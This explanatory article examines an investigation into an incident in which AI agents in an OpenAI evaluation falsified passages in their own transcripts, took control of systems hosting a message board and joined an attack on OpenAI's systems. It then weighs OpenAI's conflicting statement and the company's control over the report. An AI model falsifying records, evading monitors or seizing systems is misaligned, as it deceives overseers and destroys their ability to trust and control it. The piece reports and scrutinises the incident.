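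### Falsified passages and OpenAI's statement

About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the classifier missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. An earlier sweep for deception found none of this behaviour, and they learned of it only on their third visit.

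In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This appears to contradict the investigators' finding, which concerned transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. METR guesses that a grader checking how agents had reached their answers would have used the same kind of transcript.

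The two statements can both be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed or deleted a record after the system made it. The investigators found no successful case of that either, and an unaltered record can still contain something false. OpenAI may also have meant only that no grader or monitor was misled. The monitors were off and the grader checked only the answers, so there was little for a false passage to affect.

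If OpenAI meant that everything in those logs was true, its statement conflicts with the evidence. But it used the word "observed", so it may have been describing a different set of attempts. The investigators had sent OpenAI a draft with their finding a week before publication, so OpenAI could have explained the difference. The investigators couldn't address it, because they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and checking its claims was outside their remit.

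The first interpretation seems the most likely, but it offers limited reassurance to anyone who relies on these logs. A false entry can still mislead a monitor that reads an intact record. In the known cases, the agents' reasoning and the actions that prepared the falsification remained visible, so a careful monitor could have noticed them. The investigators acknowledge that an ambitious enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, though they would expect to have seen intermediate attempts first.

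OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the systems that hosted it, so the agents could have altered the messages before they were copied. The investigators think this unlikely, since they saw only failed attempts and the agents had little reason to try, but the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

### Who set the terms

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to count as independent. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigation also excluded the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. By contrast, the NTSB, which investigated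 the Tempe crash, is a public agency and could criticise Uber's oversight of its operators as well as the car's software.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. The investigators took no payment, but their model time was free.

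The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, then lowered the estimate to between 3% and 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change, so outsiders can't judge whether it was justified.

METR mainly answers such concerns with a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This is useful because the investigators knew what OpenAI had removed and would damage their reputation by misdescribing it. But readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

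METR is unusually open about the pressure on that judgement. It says its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It admits that these considerations influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

Companies have also had control over publication in some of METR's earlier work. For a review of safety tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model, METR (2025) signed a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. When it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

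There is some evidence that OpenAI didn't use its control to suppress the worst findings. The published report describes hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack, and it includes the finding about falsified passages, which fits poorly with OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also expanded the investigators' data, although at the start of August it had decided against collecting a broader set because of the time it would take. When the investigators wrote in a draft that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to study a fuller set.

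Readers probably lost more information to the limits on scope than to the redactions. The investigators established in detail how agents organised the attack, but they could not examine why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision.
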